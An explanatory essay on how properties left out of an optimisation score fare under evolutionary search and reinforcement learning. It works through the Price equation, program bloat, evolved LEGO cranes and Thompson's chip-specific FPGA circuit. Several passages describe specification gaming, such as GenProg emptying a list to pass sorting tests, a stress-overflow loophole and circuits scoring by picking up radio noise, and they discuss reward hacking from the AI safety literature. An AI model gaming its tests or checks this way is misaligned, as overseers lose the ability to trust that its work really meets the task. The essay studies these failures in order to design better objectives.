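# How properties left out of an objective shape what a search finds

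## What happens to a property the score leaves out

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are computer methods that find a design or behaviour by trial. A person defines a numerical score, a program uses it to rank many candidates, and the better ones shape the next round of trials. Researchers have used evolutionary algorithms to design lenses and virtual creatures, and reinforcement learning to train game players and robot controllers. Every candidate also has properties that the score leaves out, such as how much energy it uses or whether it moves the way an animal would. The final result still has some value for each of these properties, even if nobody checked them during the search.

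### Scores, weights and exchange rates

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates, each stored as a list of numbers or instructions that serves as its genome. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the computer copies a genome, randomly changes some elements of the copy, and lets some candidates breed more than others. The researcher determines which candidates breed by supplying a fitness function, which gives each one a score. The paper's example of an intuitive score for a legged robot is the distance the robot walks before it falls. The program then breeds from the controllers that got the robot farthest, since some of their offspring may get it farther still.

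Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent rather than a population. The agent acts in a real or simulated environment, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, so that actions with high reward become more likely. Reward functions and fitness functions play the same role in determining which properties go missing, so "score" refers to both here.

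Many scores add up several terms, and each term has a weight, the factor that multiplies it. A designer who cares about both distance and energy could score a walking machine like this:

score = distance − k × energy

The energy term lowers the score as energy use grows. Its weight k, in metres per joule, sets how many metres of walking one joule is worth. If k is 0.01, a candidate that walks one metre less than another scores higher if it saves more than 100 joules. Scoring distance alone is the same as setting k to zero, so the search will accept any increase in energy use for any gain in distance.

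In an invented example, walker A covers 10.0 m using 80 J, and walker B covers 9.8 m using 20 J. Scoring distance alone favours A, which uses 60 J more to go 0.2 m farther, a rate of 300 J per metre that nobody chose. A would still win if the extra 0.2 m took 60,000 J. With an energy term of weight k, A scores 10.0 − 80k and B scores 9.8 − 20k, so B wins if k is above about 0.0033 m per joule.

A weight can also be too high. A third walker that stands still covers 0 m on 0 J, scores zero whatever k is, and overtakes B once k passes 0.49. Between the two limits lies a range in which the largest usable weight is nearly 150 times the smallest, and anywhere inside it the search picks B. The designer of this walker would not have needed to know the right price of a joule with any precision. A rough guess would have served, and zero lies outside the range. (The range is this wide because A's advantage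 is so slight; closer contests leave less room.)

Amodei, Olah and colleagues make the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. Nothing in the reward protects a vase standing in the way, so the robot will probably knock it over. They write that such an objective "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest of the room, and warn that even a tiny advantage on the task can lead to major disruption elsewhere. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns the problem into a test for learning agents, a puzzle modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban. The reward depends only on reaching a goal and has no term for irreversible changes the agent makes on the way.

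### The Price equation

Choosing between two finished walkers is a single decision, but a search makes thousands of such decisions in a row and alters the candidates in between. George Price's equation, from evolutionary biology, describes the cumulative effect. Price intended it to apply beyond biology. The opening of his original article, quoted in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), describes "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general". *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) lists applications ranging from kin selection and ecology to the selection of music loops.

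The idea behind it is simple. As *The ‘algebra of evolution’* explains, the mean of anything in a population depends on how common each class of individual is and on the value inside each class. So the mean can change because some classes become more common, or because the values inside the classes change. Price wrote these as two terms:

change in the mean of z = Cov(f, z) / mean f + R

Here z is any property of the candidates, and f is fitness, which in this equation means the number of offspring a candidate leaves. Cov(f, z) is the covariance of the two across the population, which equals the mean of f × z minus the product of the two means. It is positive when candidates with many offspring tend to have high z, and negative when they tend to have low z. R is the average difference in z between an offspring and its parent, taken over all the offspring.

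If offspring copy their parents exactly, a candidate with fitness f contributes f offspring with value z. The new mean of z is then the sum of f × z divided by the sum of f, which equals the mean of f × z divided by the mean of f. Subtracting the old mean of z and putting everything over the mean of f gives a fraction whose numerator is the covariance of f and z. If offspring differ from their parents, the new mean also shifts by the average difference, which is R.

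Now take four candidates whose energy use nobody has scored.

| Candidate | Fitness (offspring) | Energy (J) | Fitness × energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Third | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Fourth | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 25 | 75 |

The covariance is 75 − 2.5 × 25 = 12.5. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 2.5 gives 5, so if offspring copy their parents, mean energy use rises from 25 J to 30 J in one generation. The ten offspring use 300 J in total, which confirms the new mean. No step in this calculation depends on whether the score included energy. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) states the equation for any quantity that depends on the genotype, and uses it as the starting point for a model of AI systems that design their own successors.

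Without new variation, the same population's mean energy rises to 33.3 J, then 35.4 J, and continues in shrinking steps towards 40 J, where only copies of the fourth candidate remain. The rise also depends on how strongly the program selects, even when the ranking is the same and the score still leaves out energy. Fitness in the equation is the number of offspring, so the score affects it only through the rule that converts scores into offspring. If the two top scorers have five offspring each and the others have none, mean energy rises from 25 J to 35 J in one generation. If the top scorer has all ten, it rises to 40 J.

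Critics have called the equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. In his view it is valuable because it defines selection in full generality, much as a child learning football needs to be told about goals. Both points apply to omitted properties. A designer cannot use the equation to predict whether fast walkers will also waste energy, because that depends on their mechanics, but it does identify the quantity to measure. Computing the covariance of energy use with fitness across a few hundred trial candidates gives a first estimate of how energy use will change, though an estimate that is good for that population may be wrong for later ones.

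### Four fates of an omitted property

In the table, the search trades away energy efficiency because using more energy raises the score. This only requires a positive covariance between energy use and score, so the tendency need only hold on average, and the gain from extra joules can be small for every candidate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that when all desirable attributes compete for the same resources, an optimiser that converges will leave every attribute missing from its objective at its minimum.

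With the energy column reversed, the candidate with one offspring uses 40 J and the candidate with four uses 10 J. The covariance becomes −12.5 and mean energy falls from 25 J to 20 J. Energy use falls even though the designer left it out of the score, because it is correlated with something the score includes. This could easily happen with real walkers, at least early on, when the worst candidates thrash about and go nowhere. Later, when every survivor walks well, the last few centimetres may take a lot of energy and the covariance may change sign, so a property that improved for the first hundred generations may get worse over the next hundred.

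If the property has no bearing on the score, the covariance is zero on average, but it can differ from zero in a single run. Programs often allot offspring partly by chance, and in a small population this can noticeably change the property's mean. Gardner treats fitness as an expectation over everything that might happen, which removes chance from the selection term. The effect of chance in an actual run is called drift. Suppose all four candidates in the table have equal prospects, and the program draws four parents at random, with repeats allowed. The expected change in mean energy is zero, but the standard deviation of the change is about 5.6 J, slightly more than the 5 J change that selection produced above. With 400 candidates and the same spread of energies, it is about 0.56 J. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* describes drift in Avida, a system in which small computer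 programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Drift enters there because each new offspring replaces a random member of the population.

The last way the property can change is through R. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses Price's equation to separate the parts of an evolutionary algorithm, and finds that the selection operator contributes only to the first term and the reproduction operators only to the second. If random changes add parts to a walker more often than they remove them, offspring may use 2 J more than their parents on average. Mean energy then rises from 25 J to 27 J without selection, and to 32 J in the population of the table. This is search bias, a method's tendency to produce some kinds of candidate more often than others, whatever the score.

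Because the two terms add, they can also cancel. A mutation bias of −5 J per generation would exactly offset the selection in the table, and mean energy would stay at 25 J. An observer might then conclude that energy had nothing to do with the score, but the mean would start to climb if a change to the mutation procedure removed the bias.

Selection and variation can together favor robustness to mutation, even though it appears nowhere in an individual's own fitness. Harris reviews a model in which fitness forms a peak over the space of possible genomes and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. On a tall, narrow peak, most offspring land on the slopes, while on a low, broad one, most land somewhere almost as good. For a genome with ten dimensions, Harris's formula gives a long-run growth factor of about 0.08 per generation for a peak of height 10 that is only as wide as the typical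 mutation, and about 0.61 for a peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide. Biologists call this advantage of the lower, broader peak the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Robustness spreads because robust parents have offspring that can still score well, so selection favors it over several generations even where it is a disadvantage in the first.

Neural network training mostly makes small adjustments to a single set of parameters, without a population. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the Price equation to this case. As the spread of a population shrinks towards a single point, the regression of fitness on the parameters becomes a gradient, the direction in which small parameter changes raise the score fastest. A training step is then a push along that gradient, rescaled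 to suit the geometry of the problem, plus a bias, which includes momentum from earlier steps, plus noise that averages to zero. These correspond roughly to selection, search bias and drift. By the chain rule, the change in an omitted property such as energy use is approximately the dot product of its gradient and the step. Energy use therefore rises when a step that raises the score also points towards higher energy use. If the push has no component along the energy-use gradient, only the bias and the noise can change energy use.

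### Starting point and environment

The equation gives only the change in a property, so the property's final value also depends on where it started. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the property, multiplied by the property's variance. If every walker in the first generation uses exactly 25 J, the variance is zero and selection cannot change energy use until mutation introduces differences. Two searches with the same score can therefore end in different places if they start from different populations. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports an experiment in Avida that took the 914 shortest self-copying programs, each eight instructions long, and evolved them separately. Almost all of them gained fitness, but one family of starting programs adapted clearly more than another. Those runs differed even in fitness, the quantity being scored,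 and separate runs are less likely still to reach the same value of an omitted property, unless it happens to be related to the score.

The environment matters because it determines how the omitted property covaries with the score. In *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution*, the experimenters scaled the resources of digital organisms to genome length, so that, mutation aside, two organisms with the same computational abilities were equally fit whatever their genome lengths. Length itself therefore had, in effect, a weight of zero. Genomes still grew, and across three levels of environmental complexity, they grew longer in the more complex environments. Those environments offered more tasks to exploit, and the organisms that performed them had longer genomes. This growth counts as a loss only if someone wanted short genomes.

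### Omission, mismeasurement and loopholes

Omission is one of several ways a search can disappoint its designer, and accounts of such failures often don't distinguish between them. In an omission, every term in the score may be what the designer wanted, but one is missing. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met the formal specification and outperformed two earlier designs by a factor of two, but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. The optics were as good as the score indicated, but the score did not include thickness.

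Mismeasurement is a fault in a term that the score includes. Peter Krcah, in the same collection, wanted virtual creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall, static towers, because a creature could also raise its score by being tall. Krcah needed a better measure of jumping, not an extra term for another property.

A loophole can arise when the formula is sound but the program that computes it returns the wrong value. Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier, using a score that favoured low mechanical stress. The search almost immediately found solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the program recorded no stress. The score already included stress, and a correct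 calculation would have given these solutions a poor score, so the fix is to correct the code.

Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction between negative side effects, where the objective ignores part of the environment, and reward hacking, where an easy solution satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. Mismeasurement and loopholes both count as reward hacking. Some cases are hard to classify. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, once "fixed" a faulty sorting routine by making it return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order. One could call this a loophole in the tests or an omission, since no test checked that the numbers were still there. Checking the contents of the list fixes the problem in either case.

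## Size: LEGO structures and evolved programs

Size is easy to track during a search because a program can count bricks or instructions exactly, and researchers have run searches both with and without a penalty for size. In the 1990s, Pablo Funes at Brandeis University evolved structures out of simulated LEGO bricks and built some of them from real ones. His first scores did not depend on how many bricks a structure used.

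### Bricks without a purpose

In *Evolving Brick structures*, Funes represents each structure as a tree. Each node represents one brick and records its size, the bricks attached to it, and their positions relative to it. Because positions are relative, an operation called crossover can cut a branch from one tree and attach it to another, carrying over the part of the structure it describes. Funes took crossover and mutation from genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs.

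Many trees describe structures that would collapse. A simulation therefore checks whether a structure can hold itself up, and Funes and Pollack (1998) admitted only stable designs to the population. The first scores measured how close a structure came to a target point. In *Reaching a target point*, Funes started each structure from a LEGO plate fixed to a table. The search produced a bridge when the target was out to one side and a descending scaffold when it was below the plate. A later crane was scored on the length of its arm, which had to hold a load at its tip.

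Funes reports that people often objected to the finished structures because they contained bricks with no apparent purpose. Such bricks are expected, because the objective gave brick count no weight. A spare brick near the base doesn't lengthen the arm or make it collapse, so a crane with the brick gets the same score as one without it, and which one survives depends on drift. Only the stability test limits spare bricks, since a heavy enough clump near the tip would make the arm fail.

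Funes then reran one of the crane experiments with a small reward for lightness, inversely proportional to the number of bricks and three orders of magnitude smaller than the main score. He shows two cranes whose arms both score 24 without this reward. With it, they score 24.0029 and 24.0040, so the first must use nearly 40% more bricks than the second.

A difference that small has almost no effect during the run. Under fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's chance of breeding is proportional to its score, so the lighter crane's chance is larger by only about one part in 22,000. The final choice takes the highest score, however, so a lead of 0.0011 is enough. The lightness term therefore decides between two equally long cranes at the end but hardly steers the search away from heavy ones. It is also unlikely to shorten the arm, because even halving the bricks in the lighter crane would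 add only 0.004 to its score.

A different selection rule would have given the same term much more influence. Many evolutionary programs use tournaments, drawing a few candidates at random and breeding from the best. The lighter crane would rank above the heavier one whenever both were drawn, and the population would lose spare bricks throughout the run.

Funes did not want that because he thinks redundant bricks are useful during the search. He argues that a search that can freely vary the number of bricks generates more combinations, any of which may lead to a better structure. For example, a later mutation might attach a counterweight to a brick that does nothing now. Funes did not measure this benefit, but evolved programs offer some support for it, since penalties on their length have made some runs fail outright. Some bricks that look redundant also turn out to be useful. The lighter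 crane kept a tall vertical column that balances the load on the arm.

### Bloat

In genetic programming the candidates are programs, usually trees whose inner nodes are operations and whose leaves are inputs or constants. The score measures how well a program does its job and often leaves out the program's length. According to *GP Theory and its Applications*, a textbook chapter, researchers began to notice in the early 1990s that average length stays roughly level for some generations and then climbs fast, typically without a matching gain in score. Researchers call this bloat, which the chapter defines as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

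Growth alone is not bloat, because runs typically start from small random programs that may be too short to solve the problem. Bloated programs take more computing time to evolve and run, are hard to interpret, and may do worse on new data.

Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, measured how large evolved programs can grow. They evolved formulas to match x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points, using four arithmetic operations, the input x and 250 constants. The target can be written as (x³ − x)², which needs only 15 nodes (eight copies of x and seven operations). But all ten runs with a population of 4,000 ended at the limit of 15 million nodes, the fastest after 2,323 generations.

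Tree size in these runs grew roughly as a power of the generation number, with an exponent between 1.1 and 1.9. At an exponent of 1.2, ten times as many generations make a tree about 16 times as large. The programs kept improving as they grew, with the error falling in hundreds or thousands of ever smaller steps. But the score did not penalize size, so a tree with a million extra nodes scored better if its error was even slightly lower.

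With only 48 trees in the population, some runs reached a million generations, and crossover created trees of almost 400 million nodes. In ten of eleven runs, the trees repeatedly grew past 64 million nodes and then shrank sharply. In the other run, more than 90% of the trees ended up with five nodes. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) had already evolved programs of more than 100 million nodes on a six-input Boolean problem and seen many generations in which the trees shrank.

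### Why programs grow

*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Walter Tackett in which average growth was proportional to selection pressure, and bloat did not occur when the search ignored fitness completely. This suggests selection, rather than a search bias towards longer programs, as the cause of bloat.

The mathematics of crossover agrees. The usual form replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. If the program chooses both parents and both branches by the same rules, the branch that goes out is on average as large as the branch that comes in. Offspring are then on average as long as their parents, which makes R in the Price equation zero. The size evolution equation expresses the result, and Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, rewrite it to show its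 direct relationship to Price's:

expected mean length in the next generation = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ)

Here ℓ is a length, p(ℓ) is the probability that selection picks a program of that length, and the sum runs over all lengths. If half the programs have 10 nodes and half have 30, the mean is 20. If selection picks the longer ones 60% of the time, the expected mean in the next generation is 22. With this kind of crossover, explaining bloat means explaining why selection favours longer programs even though the score doesn't depend on length.

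One explanation is that extra code protects working code. Crossover is more likely to damage a program than to improve it, but it does no harm when it changes code that has no effect. Suppose a program has 20 working nodes and 20 inactive ones, and crossover is equally likely to affect any node. Half of the crossovers will affect working code. With 180 inactive nodes, only a tenth will. The two programs score the same, but the longer one has more offspring as good as itself, so selection favours it over several generations, as it favours the genome on the low, broad peak. The same protection also makes a program harder to improve, since fewer changes reach the working code.

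The long runs fit this explanation well. According to Langdon and Banzhaf, the earlier Boolean runs could end in populations of trees that shared one core of working code near the root, plus a large amount of varying code that did nothing. Protection also implies that growth should eventually stop. Suppose the core has 100 nodes in a tree of 100 million. Crossover then hits the core in about one in a million offspring, or about once in 20,000 generations with a population of 48. Additional length adds almost no protection, and nearly every tree has the same fitness. Langdon and Banzhaf observed many such generations among their huge trees, and note that size may rise or fall without fitness differences.

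A second explanation, removal bias, depends on where inactive code sits. It tends to lie low in the tree, in branches smaller than average. Suppose crossover cuts out an inactive branch of 3 nodes and inserts a typical branch of 9. The child works exactly as its parent did but is 6 nodes longer. Crossovers that shorten a tree have to cut out larger branches, which are more likely to contain working code, so more of the shortened children score badly. The average change in size over all children is still zero, but the children that survive tend to be larger than their parents.

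The crossover bias theory explains growth in program size without inactive code. Repeated crossover changes the spread of program lengths but not the mean, until the population contains many tiny programs, including single nodes, and a few long ones. Tiny programs cannot solve any realistic problem, so selection discards them. If 30% of a population with a mean of 20 nodes are single-node programs, removing them raises the mean to about 28. Crossover then produces more tiny programs, and the cycle repeats.

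*GP Theory and its Applications* describes a simplified model that helps to separate these explanations. In it, Banzhaf and Langdon (2002) represented each program by only its fitness, the length of its active code and the length of its inactive code, and used a mutation operator with no bias in size. The model produced effects very similar to those in real runs. It has no trees or crossover, so neither removal bias nor crossover bias can have caused these effects. Protection is the more likely cause in the model, though the other two may still contribute in real runs.

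A fourth explanation is that a search might find long programs simply because they are so common. Above a certain length, the distribution of scores stops changing, and there are far more long programs than short ones, so nearly all programs with a given score are long. In Langdon and Banzhaf's polynomial experiment, each extra operation in a large tree, with the extra leaf it needs, multiplies the number of possible programs by about 4,000.

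But abundance cannot be the whole cause. Crossover does not sample evenly from all possible programs, and the size evolution equation shows that, without selection, it leaves mean length unchanged on average. If abundance were enough, Tackett's populations would have bloated even when selection ignored fitness, and trees of equal fitness would have kept growing. Abundance could still matter indirectly, by making longer offspring more likely to match their parents' scores. The textbook chapter concludes that no theory of bloat is universally accepted.

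### Putting length back

The simplest remedy is a hard limit on program length. When an offspring is too long, many genetic programming systems discard it and copy one of its parents instead. Parents close to the limit produce more oversized offspring, so the system copies them unchanged more often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. The chapter recommends giving oversized offspring a fitness of zero or trying the crossover again.

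Parsimony pressure, perhaps the most widely used method, subtracts a penalty for length:

adjusted score = f − c × ℓ

Here f is the original score, ℓ is the program's length, and c is the weight on length, usually a constant. If c is too small, the programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the search mostly selects for shortness and converges on tiny, useless programs. Good values of c depend on the problem, the available operations and other settings.

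The right penalty per node can also change within a run. Suppose an evolving formula starts with an error of 0.1 and later reaches 0.0001, and each node adds a penalty of 0.00001. A hundred extra nodes then add 0.001. Early on, a modest improvement in accuracy more than offsets this penalty. Later, even a perfect formula would reduce the error by only 0.0001, so no improvement could offset it.

Terence Soule and James Foster (1998) found that length penalties degrade performance in many cases, and traced the poor averages to "failed" populations that obscure the successful ones. A fixed penalty can thus ruin some runs while others succeed. Someone who can do several runs can discard the failures, but someone who does only one run risks a failure.

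Using length only as a tie-breaker avoids having to choose how much to penalize it. The shorter program wins only when two programs have equal scores. Funes's lightness bonus works in nearly the same way in the final choice between cranes. No program loses to one with a lower score, so the tie-breaker does not immediately reduce performance. It may do so later, because it removes spare material that the search could have used.

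How well a tie-breaker controls length depends on how often scores are equal. In the long Boolean runs, whole populations had identical scores for many generations, so length would have decided every contest. In the polynomial task, a program with a million extra nodes would still win if its error were smaller by a billionth. Another option is to treat length as a second score and favour programs that no other program beats on both. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for programs, can also work with several scores.

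Soule and Foster also found that the relationship between size and performance within a population reveals the effect of a length penalty. Poli and McPhee use that relationship to set the penalty itself. Their method, covariant parsimony pressure, recalculates c in every generation:

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

Var(ℓ) is the variance of program length. The formula for c comes from setting the covariance between length and the adjusted score, Cov(ℓ, f − cℓ) = Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ), to zero. If offspring numbers are proportional to the adjusted score, the selection term for length in the Price equation is also zero. Symmetric crossover makes R zero as well, so mean length should stay constant, apart from drift.

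Consider four programs:

| Program | Length | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2.6 |
| B | 20 | 7 | 4.2 |
| C | 30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| D | 40 | 9 | 3.4 |

The covariance of length and score is 17.5 and the variance of length is 125, so c is 0.14. Selection on the original score would raise the mean length from 25 to about 27.7. Selection on the adjusted score leaves it at 25. The penalty rewards a high score for a program's length. It does not simply favour short programs, since B gets the most offspring and D still does better than A.

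In the chapter's experiments, this method ran for 500 generations on a Boolean problem with six inputs. The basic version prevented runaway growth, though the mean program size drifted slightly. A variant can make the mean follow a chosen path. Poli and McPhee used it to hold the mean at 150 nodes, to raise it by one node per generation, and to make it swing between 100 and 200 nodes.

These results show that the method controls program size, but not whether the programs solve the problem. In the example, D has the best original score but gets fewer offspring than B, which could slow the search if D's extra length is useful. The covariance cannot distinguish useful growth from bloat. Early in a run, the formula would limit the growth that small random programs need, so one version applies no control until the mean size reaches 250 nodes. If shorter programs score better, c becomes negative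 and the method rewards length. The designer no longer has to guess a penalty per node, but still has to choose a length that is long enough for a solution.

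## Portability: a circuit that worked on one chip

Portability, a design's ability to work on more than one piece of hardware, is harder to score than size because a circuit diagram doesn't show it and measuring it requires a second piece of hardware. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a single chip, using a score that depended only on what the circuit did on that chip. The experiment became famous, and popular accounts have changed some of its details.

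### Two tones and no clock

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small cells that can each perform various logic functions and connect to their neighbours in various ways. Bits in the chip's memory set the functions and connections, so a computer can turn the chip into a different circuit by writing new bits. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. The genome was a string of 1,800 bits that described the whole corner.

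The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A clock would have made the task easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks during each cycle of the input. A cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible.

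To test a candidate, a computer loaded it onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the absolute difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson calibrated the score so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would get zero. Without this calibration, the search got stuck on such circuits.

The score ignored the sign of the voltage difference, so it didn't matter which tone produced the high voltage. At generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone. By generation 2,800 it was high for the 10 kHz tone instead.

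Each test took five seconds, so a generation of 50 candidates took about four minutes and the whole run took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right except for occasional spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 and then analysed the best circuit.

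### What Thompson measured

Thompson looked for the working parts by fixing the outputs of cells at 0 or 1 and checking whether performance fell. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some cells affected its behaviour even though no connected path led from them to the output. Fixing one of these in the top left corner caused only small effects, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Fixing one at the bottom right severely damaged performance. That cell's own output was unused, but two active connections ran through it.

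Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. Later analysis showed that all of these cells were on or next to the paths of signals whose exact delays were crucial to the circuit.

He then loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, performance was perfect again. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another member worked perfectly.

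Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At about 31 °C, the output was steadily high for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for every frequency below 1.6 kHz, so the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones were both well within the limits. Heating and cooling shifted these limits. At 43 °C the output sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it briefly jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit could measure time only with its own components, whose electrical properties change with temperature.

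Popular accounts are more dramatic. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* describes a chip ten cells wide and ten across, but Thompson's chip had 4,096 cells. Christ's College, Cambridge says the circuit used 37 components, five of them unconnected, and that the program "wasn't effective" on another chip. In a common version, disabling any one of the five stops the circuit from telling the tones apart, but Thompson found that most of the damage came from a single cell. In his 1997 paper, Thompson asks whether the circuit would work on another chip, but the test he reports is moving it within the same chip. In a later trial, the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same type. It was less portable than an engineer would want, but the published measurements do not show it failing completely when moved.

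### Why the circuit fitted its chip

Every candidate circuit ran on the same 100 cells. A circuit that relied on a quirk of one cell scored as well as one that would have worked anywhere, and scored better if the quirk helped. The score therefore gave no weight to portability, although it measured performance on the tones correctly.

Temperature was a partial exception. The chip's temperature varied by about 5 °C either side of 31 °C during the run, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Each five-second test was too short to cover all ten degrees, but the run lasted weeks, and a family of circuits had to keep scoring well as the chip warmed and cooled. A family that worked only at 31 °C would probably have been replaced. Thompson's objective had no term for temperature tolerance, but the temperature changes in the laboratory seem to have created some selection pressure for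 it by accident.

The circuit may also have used few cells because the search selected for something the score did not measure. Thompson notes that searches like his can favour circuits that mutations leave unharmed. In genetic programming, a program can gain this protection by growing inactive code. The genome in Thompson's experiment had a fixed length, so a circuit could gain the protection only by using fewer of the available cells.

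More recent chips have the same problem. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) first loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of one model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero, but the circuit recovered when it cooled. This was a single evolved circuit, and its frequency was unsteady even on its home chip, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But it shows that a small difference between chips can stop an evolved circuit from working. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell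 Labs, had earlier reported a milder form of the problem, in which the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on the temperature and on the individual piece of silicon.

### Four chips at once

As a remedy, Thompson proposed in the 1997 paper to test every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer. He did not promise success, since no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

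Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, tried this with four chips. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, describe the experiment in detail. The chips were of the same type but differed in such things as temperature and power supply, and the candidate occupied a different region on each. The task was again to separate 1 kHz from 10 kHz. Each chip gave the candidate its own result, and the lowest of the four became its score:

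score = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

Scoring a circuit by its minimum across chips instead of its average can change which circuit ranks higher. Suppose one circuit gets 10 on three chips and 2 on the fourth, while another gets 7 on all four. The first has the higher average, 8 against 7, but the lower minimum, 2 against 7. Improving it further on the three good chips would not raise its minimum score.

The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output, and cooling it to −50 °C did not disturb it. An ordinary digital simulation reproduced its behaviour without fine adjustment, whereas simulations of the first circuit had never worked. The new circuit evidently depended much less on the physical details of one chip. In exchange, it reacted more slowly, taking a few input cycles to register a change of tone when half a cycle would have been enough.

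The varied conditions may not fully explain the circuit's portability, because the experimenters also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal from an external crystal, which the evolved circuits could use or ignore. The crystal's frequency is nearly the same whatever chip it is connected to, so the clock made a portable solution easier to find, and testing on four chips made portable solutions score higher. Running the search with the clock on a single chip would show how much each contributed.

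The experiment also had an ordinary penalty for unwanted switching. For each chip, Thompson and Layzell counted how often the output dropped from high to low during a test and subtracted a weighted amount for every drop beyond the first. They could include this penalty because they could count the switching directly, but they had no such count for portability.

### Test conditions in place of a term

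A simplified model shows how varied tests can do the work of a penalty. Suppose a circuit's performance at temperature T is p − s(T − 30)². Here p is its performance at 30 °C, and s measures how quickly performance falls as the temperature moves away from 30 °C. If every test runs at 30 °C, the score is p and s has weight zero. If the designer tests at 20, 30 and 40 °C and takes the average, the result is

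score = p − s × (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = p − 66.7s

The score now penalises sensitivity to temperature, although the designer never wrote a term for it. The spread of the test temperatures determines the weight of this penalty. Testing at 10, 30 and 50 °C doubles the range and quadruples the weight to 266.7. If the score uses the worst result instead of the average, the weight is 100 for the original range and 400 for the doubled one.

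This is often an easier choice for the designer. An engineer usually has some idea how hot and how cold a product will get, but would struggle to say how many points of performance a unit of s is worth. Testing on several chips goes further, because the designer doesn't even need to know which physical differences between chips matter. (Robot trainers use rough terrain in a similar way.)

The method fails when the conditions that matter stay the same in every test. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. Layzell gave the search ten transistors, a board of programmable switches to connect them, and a target of 25 kHz. Early attempts had rewarded only oscillation, which random transistor circuits almost never produce. He therefore also rewarded output strength, even if the signal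 was just noise, to give the search a starting point.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. An oscilloscope showed the frequency of these signals fluctuating rapidly, but they were steady enough during the 2-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score.

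A longer measurement would have exposed these circuits, so the way the score measured frequency was partly at fault. But a circuit that picked up a perfectly steady 25 kHz transmission would have passed a measurement of any length. To reject it, Layzell would have needed to test candidates away from the source, for example in a shielded box. The score did not require circuits to work independently of their surroundings, and the surroundings did not vary enough to eliminate those that depended on them.

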